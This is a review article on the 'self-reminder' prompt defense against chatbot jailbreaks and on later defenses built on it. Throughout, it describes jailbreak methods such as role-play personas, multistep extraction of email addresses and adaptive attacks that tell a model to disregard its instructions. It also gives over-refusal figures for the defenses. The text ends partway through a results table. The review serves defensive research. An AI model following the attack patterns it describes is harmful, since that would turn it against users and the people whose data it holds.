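# The self-reminder defense against chatbot jailbreaks: its reception and influence in later research

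## What is the self-reminder, and what did its authors find?

The self-reminder is a method for defending chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful answers it has been trained to refuse. The method adds one short passage before the user's message and another after it, both telling the model to answer responsibly. Because it changes only the prompt, and not the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) or its way of generating text, the self-reminder is a prompt-level defense. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and tested it on four models of that year.

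### Jailbreaks and system prompts

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early account of why this training can fail. They describe a jailbreak as sending a modified prompt P′ in place of a prompt P that the model would refuse. The attack succeeds if the reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P.

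Wei and colleagues trace such successes to two weaknesses in training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict so that a refusal becomes unlikely. The second is mismatched generalization. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to answer a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts the researchers tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023.

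Researchers still use this account. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalization, with the hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually can succeed in combination. Jailbreaks, or something close to them, also still occur. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots despite their initial refusals.

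A company that builds a product on someone else's chatbot usually can't retrain it, but it can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) puts system prompts at the top of an instruction hierarchy, so a model told by its developer not to produce copyrighted material should refuse a user who asks for some. The software doesn't enforce this ranking. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models learn it in training, which leaves it open to both accident and manipulation. In one test, they added between one and twenty if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. The pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, even with no attacker involved. A defense made of instructions depends on this learned and imperfect obedience.

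### The wording and the reasons for it

The self-reminder places the user's message between two passages. The first starts "You should be a responsible ChatGPT", tells the model not to generate harmful or misleading content, and asks it to answer the query that follows "in a responsible way". The second starts with "Remember" and repeats the first instruction almost word for word. Xie and colleagues call the whole wrapper a system prompt, although half of it comes after the user's message, where a system prompt doesn't normally go. Anyone who can send text to a model can add the wrapper, without access to the model's internals.

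The authors give several reasons for expecting the self-reminder to work. Psychologists have studied self-reminders in people, which are mental or external cues that help someone stick to an intended behavior, and the authors thought the technique might carry over because language models show some human-like patterns of reasoning. Earlier research had also found that models can check and correct their own answers to some extent. Finally, many jailbreaks steer ChatGPT into a "mode" in which the usual rules supposedly don't apply, and 57 of the 58 jailbreak prompts in the main experiment set up a persona of this sort. The authors reasoned that if text in a prompt can put the model into a harmful mode, text wrapped around the prompt might hold it in a responsible one.

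The psychology is best read as the source of the idea, because none of the experiments examines whether anything inside the model resembles a person being reminded. The authors leave open how language models reason with or without the reminder. The article also contains a simpler explanation that needs no analogy with people. Developers train models to follow instructions, jailbreaks exploit that tendency, and the self-reminder uses it for defense.

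Yueqi Xie, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Fangzhao Wu, of Microsoft Research Asia, conceived the idea. Jingwei Yi and Jiawei Shao implemented the models and ran the experiments. The team released a preprint before the journal article, which was published on December 12, 2023. The two have nearly identical titles, and later bibliographies don't always treat them as one work. *AutoJailbreak* (2024), for example, lists both, with Wu as first author of the preprint. "Wu et al." and "Xie et al." can therefore refer to the same defense.

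### The main experiment

The team started with the 76 jailbreak prompts on Jailbreak Chat, a public website that collected them. They set aside two that needed manual adjustment for each task, tried the rest on ChatGPT with no defense, and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time. They combined each of these with ten malicious instructions to make 580 test prompts. Five of the instructions asked for misinformation, such as a text on the benefits of eating glass, and five asked for what they call toxic content, such as a phishing email. They ran every test prompt five times with the reminder and five times without it, so each model's average in either condition comes from 2,900 answers.

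Their measure was the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ all attacks attempted

A lower attack success rate is better for the defender. The team had tens of thousands of answers to classify, too many to read by hand, and the preprint's supplement, *Supplementary Information for “Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder”*, describes how they did it. They added a request for a particular marker word to each malicious instruction, and counted the attack as successful if the word appeared in the answer. Separately, they asked ChatGPT to judge whether the answer contained the harmful content. They accepted the result when the two verdicts agreed, which happened about 90% of the time, and a person checked the rest.

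Checked against 400 answers that the team labeled by hand, half with the reminder and half without, the agreed verdicts were correct more than 98% of the time. The marker word had a small effect of its own. On a sample of the data, the reminder lowered attack success from 65.74% to 22.04% when the instructions had no marker, and from 68.89% to 19.63% when they had one. Xie and colleagues call the difference insignificant. The marker makes the reminder look slightly more effective, but not by enough to change the overall finding.

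These are the averages over all 580 prompts. The last column gives the fall as a share of the undefended rate.

| Model (2023 version) | Attack success without reminder | Attack success with reminder | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 77% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% | 20% |

The reminder had a large effect on ChatGPT for two passages of text that are so easy to add, and the averages barely changed across the five runs. But those runs repeated the same prompts, so they can't show how well the reminder would work against different ones. The team also kept only jailbreaks that already worked on ChatGPT. The 67.21% success rate therefore doesn't apply to a random prompt from the website, and the team tested GPT-4, Llama-2 and Vicuna on attacks chosen for their effect on a different model.

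Vicuna is the exception, an open model made by further training Meta's Llama without the emphasis on human values that went into the other three. Xie and colleagues attribute its different result to this, arguing that a reminder can only recall a model to values it has already learned in training. The comparison with Llama-2 gives this some support, since both are open models with 13 billion parameters and Llama-2 did have safety training. But the two differ in other ways, and a model that was worse at following instructions wrapped around a message would produce the same pattern. The article does not test one model before and after safety training, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

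The kind of harm also made a difference. With the reminder, the five misinformation instructions still succeeded on ChatGPT about 24% of the time on average, against about 14% for the toxic ones. On GPT-4, only misinformation instructions succeeded. The authors suggest that toxic requests are more openly harmful, often contain telltale words such as "blackmail", and may have received more attention during the original safety training.

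### Changes to the wording

The team tested the wrapper's opening and closing passages separately on ChatGPT, and neither did as well as the two together. The opening passage was the more useful half. The authors guess that this is because roles are often stated at the start of texts in the training data, so an instruction placed there does more to set the context.

They also wrote two versions of the reminder in different tones, one warning the model and one praising it. All three versions worked, and the praising one did slightly better than the others. The authors connect this to findings on praise in classrooms, but a small difference between three hand-written texts seems like weak evidence for that connection.

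A more systematic search produced a better reminder. The team asked ChatGPT to write five pairs of passages, added their own, and used GPT-4 to improve each pair in rounds. In each round they measured how often attacks got past the current wording, showed GPT-4 five of the failures, asked it why they had happened, and then asked for a rewrite that addressed those reasons. They stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if attack success fell below 5%. To avoid tuning the reminder to the test prompts, they ran the search on a separate set of 370 prompts, built from 37 other jailbreaks and ten other instructions. All the machine-written versions lowered attack success on ChatGPT, and the optimized one lowered it substantially. It reads much like the original, except for an explicit instruction to "refuse any requests that involve harmful or misleading content".

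So the defense works with different wordings, although some work better than others. A weak score for a reminder may therefore be partly due to its wording, which matters when comparing results.

### Privacy attacks and attackers who know about the defense

The team next tested a different harm, the disclosure of private information. They tried to make ChatGPT reveal 200 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the bankrupt energy company. They called the half at Enron's own domain "frequent" and the rest "infrequent".

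Asking ChatGPT directly for an email address almost never worked, with or without the reminder, so that part of the test showed very little about the defense. A single jailbreak prompt got ChatGPT to give an address for 62.60% of the frequent emails, and the reminder cut this to 21.00%. The reminder was much less effective against a multistep jailbreak, which spreads the attack over several turns of conversation. It lowered the share of emails for which ChatGPT gave an address from 93.20% to 80.00% for frequent emails, and from 88.60% to 78.60% for infrequent ones. Some of these addresses were wrong, but with the reminder in place the multistep attack still recovered the right one for 46.40% of the frequent emails. The authors suspect that material the attacker plants earlier in the conversation weakens the reminder's effect. The clearest failure in the article was against this multistep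 attack, which other researchers had already published and had not designed with the self-reminder in mind.

An adaptive attack is designed or optimized with knowledge of the defense it faces. Such attacks are the standard worry about any published defense, because attackers can learn how it works. Xie and colleagues wrote two by hand, each wrapping an existing jailbreak in an extra layer of text that instructed ChatGPT to disregard the system's instructions outside that layer. They report that the self-reminder was "generally robust" to both. They also found that the two attacks succeeded at different rates despite giving similar instructions, and left the reason to future research.

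That last observation weakens the reassuring one. If the wording of an adaptive attack changes its success rate, an attacker would try many wordings and keep the best, and we can infer little from two attempts about how well the best would work. The authors ran an automated search for better reminders but not for better attacks. Later researchers did test reminders against attacks optimized in this way.

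### Effects on ordinary use

To check whether the reminder made ChatGPT worse at other work, the team compared its scores on twelve standard language tasks with and without it. Most scores hardly changed, with summarization and translation staying within half a point. Some rose. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, the score went from 79.88 to 82.64. The largest fall was on MNLI, where the model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and accuracy dropped from 72.90 to 69.03. When the team let ChatGPT answer freely, they found that the reminder made it reason more before answering, and they think this extra caution pushed it towards the "neither" option on MNLI.

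These tests show that the reminder left ChatGPT's general language ability mostly intact. They show little about over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request after mistaking it for a harmful one, because nothing in a translation exercise looks dangerous. A model could do well on all twelve tasks and still refuse to answer a novelist's question about poisons. Later studies measured over-refusal directly.

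The preprint's supplement includes three borderline questions: how to buy a gun in California, how to buy marijuana there, and how to find a surrogate mother. ChatGPT answered all three with the reminder in place, but more cautiously, and it opened with remarks about its responsibilities as an AI. For surrogacy, it had suggested agencies, matching websites, personal referrals and a lawyer without the reminder. Adding the reminder replaced most of these practical steps with general advice to consult professionals. These examples show that a reminder can make an answer less useful without causing a refusal, but three are too few to estimate how often this happens.

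Xie and colleagues acknowledge much of this among their limitations. They say that standard tasks can't capture the effect on every type of query, and that the repeated talk of responsibility may annoy users without informing them. They also expect their dataset to need regular updates because models are changing so fast. All of the ChatGPT figures come from a single March 2023 version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301.

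## How did in-context defense and goal prioritization build on it?

The self-reminder instructs the model to be responsible, but it includes no example of a responsible answer and no instruction for cases where the safe answer is unhelpful. Two other prompt-level defenses from 2023 each filled one of these gaps. In-context defense adds a few example refusals of harmful requests before the user's message, and goal prioritization adds an instruction to put safety above helpfulness when the two conflict. In the papers that introduced them, both methods had lower attack success rates than the self-reminder.

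### In-context defense: showing the model refusals

Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, used it in both directions. Examples of a chatbot answering harmful requests made models more likely to answer the next one, and examples of refusals made them less likely to. (The lead author is Zeming Wei, not the Alexander Wei of *Jailbroken*.)

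They object to the self-reminder only briefly, writing that it is limited in "scalability and flexibility" and that examples are easier to vary and scale up. A developer who wants more protection can add more examples, but it is less clear how to extend a reminder. They also count it as an advantage that their method leaves the system message unchanged. This is hardly an advantage over the original self-reminder, which doesn't need access to the system message either.

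To set up the defense, a developer collects some harmful requests and sends them to a safety-trained model without any jailbreak, so that it refuses. The developer then places these pairs of requests and refusals before each user message, as if they were earlier turns of the conversation. With k pairs and a new message x, the model reads:

[x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x]

Each numbered x is a harmful request and each y is its refusal. In the paper's sample prompt, a user asks for a bomb-making tutorial and the assistant declines because bombs are illegal and dangerous. The examples don't have to match the topic of the user's message, so the same ones can be used in every conversation.

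### How many examples should be enough?

Wei and colleagues give a theoretical argument that a few examples can be enough. They treat the model as a mixture of two imaginary models, one that gives harmful answers and one that gives safe ones. Their theorem gives a sufficient number of refusals:

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/(1−λ)) + ln(1/ε))

- k is the number of refusal examples, and ln is the natural logarithm.
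- λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is the weight of the harmful component in the mixture. Safety training pushes it towards 0.
- ε (epsilon) is the tolerance. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the expected harmfulness of the model's answer may exceed that of the safe component alone by at most ε.
- Δ (delta) measures how different the components are. For any harmful request, the safe component's preferred refusal is more than e^Δ times as likely to come from the safe component as from the harmful one.

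Each refusal in the prompt is therefore evidence that the safe component is producing the conversation. After k refusals, the harmful component's likelihood relative to the safe one shrinks by a factor of at least e^(kΔ). The paper shows that the excess harmfulness is then at most (2/(1−λ)) × e^(−kΔ). Requiring this to be at most ε and solving for k gives the bound.

If λ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and Δ = 2, the three logarithms are about 0.69, 0.11 and 3.00, which add up to 3.79. Dividing by 2 gives 1.90, so two examples are enough. These values are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on Δ. With Δ = 0.5, it would take eight examples.

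For an attacker who shows the model harmful answers, the bound has ln(1/λ) in place of ln(1/(1−λ)), which makes the attacker's task harder when λ is small. If λ = 0.001 and the other values stay the same, the attacker needs six examples and the defender still needs two. Consistent with this, the attack on GPT-4 succeeded 1% of the time with five harmful examples and 46% with ten, while the defense used only one or two refusals.

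The theorem rests on strong assumptions. One is that both components are equally likely to produce any given request, so only the answers in the prompt count as evidence. But a jailbreak usually works through the wording of the request. Within the theory, such a prompt could do much damage only by making the safe component answer harmfully. The bound would then be little help, because it only brings the model close to the safe component's own level of harm.

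The theory also lets examples shift weight between the components without changing how either one would answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from a similar view of examples as evidence in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, but they find that the effect of examples depends on the rest of the prompt. Adding examples raised the rate of safe answers by an average of 2.0% when the system prompt gave the model a role, such as a safe assistant, but lowered it by an average of 6.6% when the system prompt set a task, such as generating safe responses. They suggest that examples distract the model from a task instruction. If safe examples could only add weight to a safe component, they would never make a model less safe. The self-reminder contains both a role and a task, so it is hard to predict from these results how well it would combine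 with examples.

Finally, the theorem requires a single Δ that holds for every harmful request, and Wei and colleagues don't estimate Δ or λ for any real model. The bound gives a reason to expect that a few examples could help, but a developer can't use it to choose how many examples to use.

### Results against black-box attacks

A black-box attack sees only the model's answers. Wei and colleagues tried two of them on harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of about 500. The transferred-suffix attack adds a string of characters that an automated search has optimized on other models. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies. These are the attack success rates:

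| Model | Attack | No defense | Self-reminder | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Transferred suffix | 60% | 39% | 12% | 4% |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 59% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-2 | Transferred suffix | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2 | PAIR | 26% | 25% | 16% | 2% |
| Qwen | Transferred suffix | 35% | 32% | 22% | 21% |
| Qwen | PAIR | 43% | 34% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | Transferred suffix | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
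| GPT-4 | PAIR | 20% | 16% | 8% | 2% |

Two example refusals did at least as well as the reminder in every row, and often much better. No defense helped much against PAIR on Vicuna, where a single refusal did slightly worse than the reminder. Two refusals nearly stopped the suffix attacks on Vicuna but left PAIR's success rate at 48%, which illustrates how little the bound can predict about a particular attack.

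The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the reminder. Wei and colleagues put it only in the system message, although Xie and colleagues had found that reminder text both before and after the user's message worked better than either one alone. The refusals may also have had an advantage, because Wei and colleagues took them from the same collection as the test requests.

In-context defense did poorly when the attacker also used examples. On Vicuna, attacks with ten harmful examples succeeded 87% of the time with no defense and 56% of the time when the defender added two example refusals. An attacker with plenty of room in the prompt can outnumber the defender's examples.

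Wei and colleagues found that in-context defense caused almost no loss of quality in ordinary use. With two example refusals, GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of 10, rose from 8.89 to 9.24, while Vicuna's fell from 6.68 to 6.59. They didn't run the self-reminder on these tests. In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) later reported a large drop in GPT-4's MT-Bench score with in-context defense, from 9.32 to 6.67. The two papers share three authors, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference, and the effect on GPT-4 remains unclear.

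### Goal prioritization: ranking safety above helpfulness

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, trace jailbreaks to a conflict between helpfulness and safety, much like the competing objectives in *Jailbroken*. They argue that ordinary training teaches a model to refuse plainly harmful questions, but not whether to prioritize safety or helpfulness when they conflict in an unfamiliar prompt. They see the same gap in the self-reminder, which tells the model that safety matters but not whether it matters more than helpfulness.

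Their prompt has three parts:

- **The ranking.** The model must "always prioritize safety goal over helpfulness goal", which means refusing if an answer could be harmful and otherwise answering thoroughly.
- **Two examples.** In one, a user asks how to get good grades and receives a full answer. In the other, a user presses for bomb-making steps and receives a refusal. In-context defense, by contrast, shows only refusals.
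- **Written internal thoughts.** Before its final response, the model writes a short assessment of whether answering would break the ranking. A developer can hide this text from users.

The goal prioritization paper combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions to make 1,000 test samples. The questions were chosen because they had been especially successful in earlier attacks, and a trained classifier judged the answers. Unlike Wei and colleagues' paper, it tested the reminder with text on both sides of the user's message. The win rates below measure how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on 100 harmless requests from the AlpacaEval set.

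| Model | Attack success: no defense | Self-reminder | Goal prioritization | Win rate: no defense | Self-reminder | Goal prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% | 78% | 72% | 68% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 84% | 76% | 84% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% | 95% | 86% | 92% |
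| Llama-2-7B | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 88% | 75% | 74% |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 91% | 74% | 81% |

Goal prioritization did better than the reminder on every model, but the margin varied widely. On ChatGPT, most of the gap came from elaborate prompts. Jailbreaks that asked the model to play several characters succeeded 65.7% of the time against the reminder and 5.0% against goal prioritization. In one published example, ChatGPT with the reminder refused as one character and complied as the other. For suffixes and scrambled text, attack success rates under the two defenses differed by no more than about two percentage points.

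The Vicuna results bear on a question Xie and colleagues left open, whether a reminder does little for Vicuna because the model lacks safety training or because it follows instructions poorly. In these tests, the reminder lowered attack success by 12 to 14 percentage points on all three sizes of Vicuna, while goal prioritization lowered it by 23 points on the smallest and 49 on the largest. Zhang and colleagues attribute this increase to larger models following instructions better. It seems that a model with little safety training can still refuse reliably if the prompt spells out what to do and the model is capable enough to follow it.

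On a second test of 3,255 samples covering more varied harms, attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 31.3% of the time with the reminder and 2.2% with goal prioritization. On Llama-2-7B the two defenses were almost equal, at 7.2% and 7.0%. Goal prioritization's advantage was also smaller on a January 2024 version of GPT-4, where attacks from the original samples succeeded 11.9% of the time with no defense, 2.3% with the reminder and 0.5% with goal prioritization.

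The effect on ordinary answers depended on the question set. Goal prioritization had a higher win rate than the reminder for five of the seven models on AlpacaEval, but the reminder had the higher win rate for six of the seven on VicunaEval, a set of 80 harmless questions. The worst case was Vicuna-7B, whose VicunaEval win rate was 72.5% with no defense, 73.8% with the reminder and 50.0% with goal prioritization. The paper attributes this partly to small models giving much shorter answers under the longer prompt. It describes general performance under the two defenses as "similar", which fits the larger models better than the smaller ones.

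### Is it the ranking that helps?

To see what each part of the prompt contributed, Zhang and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT test with parts removed. Attack success rose from 3.6% to 10.8% without the two examples, and to 10.5% without the internal thoughts. They removed only one of these at a time, so they never tested the ranking alone.

This leaves their main argument against the self-reminder unproven. All of these prompts did much better than the reminder's 28.1%, but unlike the reminder, they also gave the model examples or asked it to assess the request in writing. A reminder with the same two examples and the same request for internal thoughts would have been a more informative comparison. The exact wording seems less important. Across seven versions of the full prompt, with different examples or a rephrased instruction, attack success on ChatGPT averaged 4.5%, with a standard deviation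 of 1.8 points.

The goal prioritization paper also went beyond a prompt-level defense by building the ranking of safety and helpfulness into training. The training data paired each harmful request with two opposite rankings, so the model learned to refuse when the instruction put safety first and to comply when it put helpfulness first. Training on only one ranking might have taught it to ignore the instruction. Attack success on Llama-2-13B was 6.6% after this training, compared with 20.3% after ordinary training on refusals. When the training data contained no jailbreaks, the rates were 34.0% and 56.8%, respectively.

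### Searching for better protective text

Xie and colleagues had already used GPT-4 to improve their reminder in rounds, and in 2024 several groups took automatic optimization further. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) searched for a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Their method repeatedly picked the attack that worked best against the current suffix, then swapped tokens to make a refusal more likely. On GPT-4, the suffix cut the success rate of the PAIR attack from 50% to 6%, compared with 10% for a defense that used examples. On Vicuna, though, handwritten jailbreaks succeeded 70% of the time against the suffix and 41% against the examples. They didn't compare the suffix with the self-reminder.

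Mo and colleagues' method, Prompt Adversarial Tuning, alternates between improving an attack and improving a protective prefix, and includes harmless questions in the search to keep the model useful. On Vicuna-7B, the average attack success rate was 1.8% with the prefix and 70.8% with what they call the self-reminder, the same as with no defense. But the text they list as the self-reminder is the ranking sentence from goal prioritization, without examples or internal thoughts. They had accidentally run nearly the same test that Zhang and colleagues left out. The ranking sentence alone cut Llama-2's average from 32.6% to 1.4%, so it can be very effective on some models. On Vicuna-7B, the rates oddly matched the undefended ones exactly for all five attacks, so the model may not have received the text properly.

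*Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest comparison with the actual reminder, although it used only the reminder's closing sentence, the less useful half in Xie and colleagues' tests. Its method starts from a handwritten sentence, has a language model rewrite it many times, and keeps the versions that best combine refusals of jailbreaks with helpful answers to ordinary questions. On Llama-2-7B, the reminder's sentence cut average attack success from 51.5% to 6.3%, and the patch cut it to 3.8%. The AlpacaEval win rate differed more, at 64.8% with the reminder and 83.0% with the patch. On Mistral-7B, a model with weaker safety training, attack success was only 2.0% with the patch, compared with 48.2% with the reminder, but the patch had the lower win rate (75.1% against 88.8%).

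Goal prioritization did worse than the reminder on Llama-2-7B in these tests, with 10.0% attack success and a win rate of only 34.3%. But Xiong and colleagues used its general prompt rather than the separate one Zhang and colleagues had written for Llama-2 because the model seemed to have trouble with the general one.

The winning patch for Llama-2 reads "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question" and doesn't mention safety. Another patch from the same project tells Llama-2 to "stay alert" and avoid "harmful or misleading content", which is almost a paraphrase of the self-reminder. It allowed fewer attacks than the winning patch (2.5% on average) but had a lower win rate (70.7%).

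## How did it become a standard baseline, and what do papers test under its name?

A baseline is an existing method that researchers test alongside a new one for comparison. Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used the self-reminder as a baseline in 2023, and researchers were still doing so in November 2026. But researchers have tested different texts under that name, and in one recent paper it refers to a different kind of defense, so the self-reminder's scores are hard to compare across papers.

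### From new defense to standard baseline

*All in How You Ask for It*, a January 2024 paper about a new attack, describes the self-reminder as simple and effective against jailbreaks that people write by hand in ordinary language. Several other defenses at the time worked mainly against strings of nonsense characters. The paper adds that nobody yet knew how well the reminder would work against the strongest attacks.

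A month later, Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, used the self-reminder as a baseline for self-refinement, in which a model criticizes its own harmful answer and then rewrites it. They tried 619 jailbreak prompts on Starling and Zephyr, two small open models with little safety training. The reminder lowered attack success from 74.1% to 48.8% on Starling and from 79.7% to 64.4% on Zephyr. One round of self-refinement lowered it to 2.0% and 5.3%. But self-refinement had an advantage, because the separate model that decided which answers needed rewriting also scored the final results.

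Surveys of jailbreak defenses don't agree on where the reminder belongs. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) divides prompt-level defenses into detecting harmful prompts, altering the user's prompt, and writing a protective system prompt. The self-reminder would fit best in the last group, but it isn't one of the survey's four examples there. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) uses the same three groups. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, list self-reminders under "prompt optimization", which they define as refining prompts automatically. That definition fits the version Xie and colleagues improved with GPT-4, but not the handwritten one they used for their main results.

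The 2024 survey also covers GradSafe, a later defense by Yueqi Xie and other colleagues, which detects unsafe prompts instead of reminding the model to be responsible. It compares a prompt's gradients, the values that would be used to adjust the model's weights in training, with a safety-related pattern and flags the prompt if they are similar enough. Unlike the self-reminder, GradSafe needs access to the model's internals.

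In 2026, at least three papers on new defenses included a baseline called the self-reminder:

- In June, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DOUBTPROBE*, compared it with in-context defense, goal prioritization and several other methods.
- In August, Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compared it with a system that writes a new rule whenever an attack gets through.
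- In November, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tried it on diffusion language models. Most chatbots write one token after another, but these models start with an answer made of blanks and fill in many of them at each step.

Hazimeh and colleagues say they chose their baselines by following earlier work on diffusion models. Once a method has appeared in a few comparisons, later researchers have a reason to keep including it, because it makes their results easier to compare with previous ones.

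The other likely reasons are inferred. The self-reminder came early, and anyone can copy its two passages from the article. Xie and colleagues also released code, from which Yin and colleagues took the optimized version. The defense needs no training or access to weights, so it is easy to try on almost any chatbot. The 2024 and 2025 surveys both mention this advantage for prompt-level defenses in general.

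### Different tests under one name

The reminder's two passages work better together than separately, so a researcher who uses only one of them, or moves all the text to the system message, may be testing a weaker defense. The closing passage probably helps because the model reads it last, just before answering, so it can counter instructions in the jailbreak. Text in the system message comes before anything the attacker has written.

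The reminder's placement might explain one disagreement between papers. Wei and colleagues put the reminder only in the system message, and it usually did much worse than in-context defense with two example refusals. Kim and colleagues used a system prompt and a reminder after the user's message. The reminder then did better than in-context defense on Starling (48.8% against 55.0%) and about the same on Zephyr (64.4% against 63.3%). But the models and attacks also differed, so this is only weak evidence that placement was the cause.

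A smaller problem is that the original reminder calls the model ChatGPT, and Hazimeh and colleagues kept that name for three other models. The reminder still worked fairly well, so the right name can't be essential. They didn't test whether a neutral word such as "assistant" would work better.

Hu and Hooi's version departs furthest from the original. They cite Xie and colleagues for their "Self-Reminder" baseline, but describe a model that repeatedly analyzes its previous answers, writes feedback on them, and adds the feedback to later prompts. The original reminder is fixed text, and the model never reviews an answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, classifies reminders as prompt modification and repeated self-review as inference-time self-refinement. Kim and colleagues' results show that reminders and self-refinement can perform very differently.

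Hu and Hooi also test a baseline called "Defense Prompt", which gives the model a safety prompt and sounds closer to the original self-reminder. Attacks succeeded less often against the self-reflection method than against the safety prompt in 10 of 12 combinations of model and attack, as scored by their automated judge. CodeChameleon, an attack that hides requests in code, succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B 57.0% of the time with no defense, 57.0% with the safety prompt and 45.5% with self-reflection. A reader who took the 45.5% as the original reminder's result would probably overestimate how well the reminder works.

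The table lists what each paper ran as the self-reminder, including those from earlier sections.

| Paper | Year | What it tested as the self-reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2023 | Reminder in the system message only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2023 | Reminder before and after the user's message |
| Kim and colleagues | 2024 | System prompt, plus a reminder after the user's message |
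| Mo and colleagues | 2024 | The ranking sentence from goal prioritization |
| Xiong and colleagues | 2024 | The closing sentence only |
| Yin and colleagues | 2026 | Handwritten and optimized versions, tested separately |
| Hu and Hooi | 2026 | Repeated self-reflection |
| Hazimeh and colleagues | 2026 | Original text before and after the user's message, with "ChatGPT" kept |

### Results on diffusion models

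Since Hazimeh and colleagues used the original text in the original positions, their paper is a good test of whether the defense carries over to a new kind of model. Their own method, ReFuse, uses two small classifiers that read the model's internal values before it writes anything. They trained the classifiers on 2,048 requests labeled as harmful or harmless. They also tested the protective suffix from Zhou and colleagues, and DiffuGuard, a defense designed for diffusion models. These are average attack success rates over nine kinds of attack:

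| Model | No defense | Self-reminder | Protective suffix | DiffuGuard | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 63.29% | 28.41% | 43.46% | 46.09% | 3.31% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 61.05% | 26.62% | 42.53% | 44.73% | 3.99% |
| Dream-7B | 44.27% | 13.86% | 17.34% | 19.71% | 13.23% |

The reminder did better than both other existing defenses on all three models, including the defense made for those models. The suffix was at a disadvantage because Zhou and colleagues had optimized it before these models existed. A plain English instruction seems more likely to work on a new model than a string of tokens tuned to old ones.

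ReFuse did much better than the reminder on the two LLaDA models but only slightly better on Dream, where the two defenses failed against different attacks. ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside another task, succeeded 87.22% of the time against ReFuse and 8.89% against the reminder. DIJA, which exploits the way diffusion models fill in blanks, succeeded 22.86% of the time against ReFuse and 89.14% against the reminder.

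The reminder also made the LLaDA models more likely to refuse questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. On LLaDA-8B, refusals rose from 12.22% to 20.56% with the reminder and to 15.56% with ReFuse. On Dream, refusals fell from 28.33% to 27.49% with the reminder but rose to 33.33% with ReFuse.

### Self-reminder, in-context defense and goal prioritization side by side

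Yin and colleagues tested all three prompt defenses on Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, with the same attacks. Their method, DoubtProbe, has a language model summarize the user's request and then rebuild the request from the summary alone. If important details go missing, DoubtProbe treats this as a sign that something was hidden in the request and blocks it. A separate check looks for openly harmful requests.

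The upper rows of the table give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of harmless requests that the system refused. The AlpacaEval requests are ordinary, while the OR-Bench ones look suspicious. GCG and DSN search automatically for text that makes a model comply.

| Test | No defense | Self-reminder, handwritten | Self-reminder, optimized | In-context defense | Goal prioritization | DoubtProbe |
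|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak Chat prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
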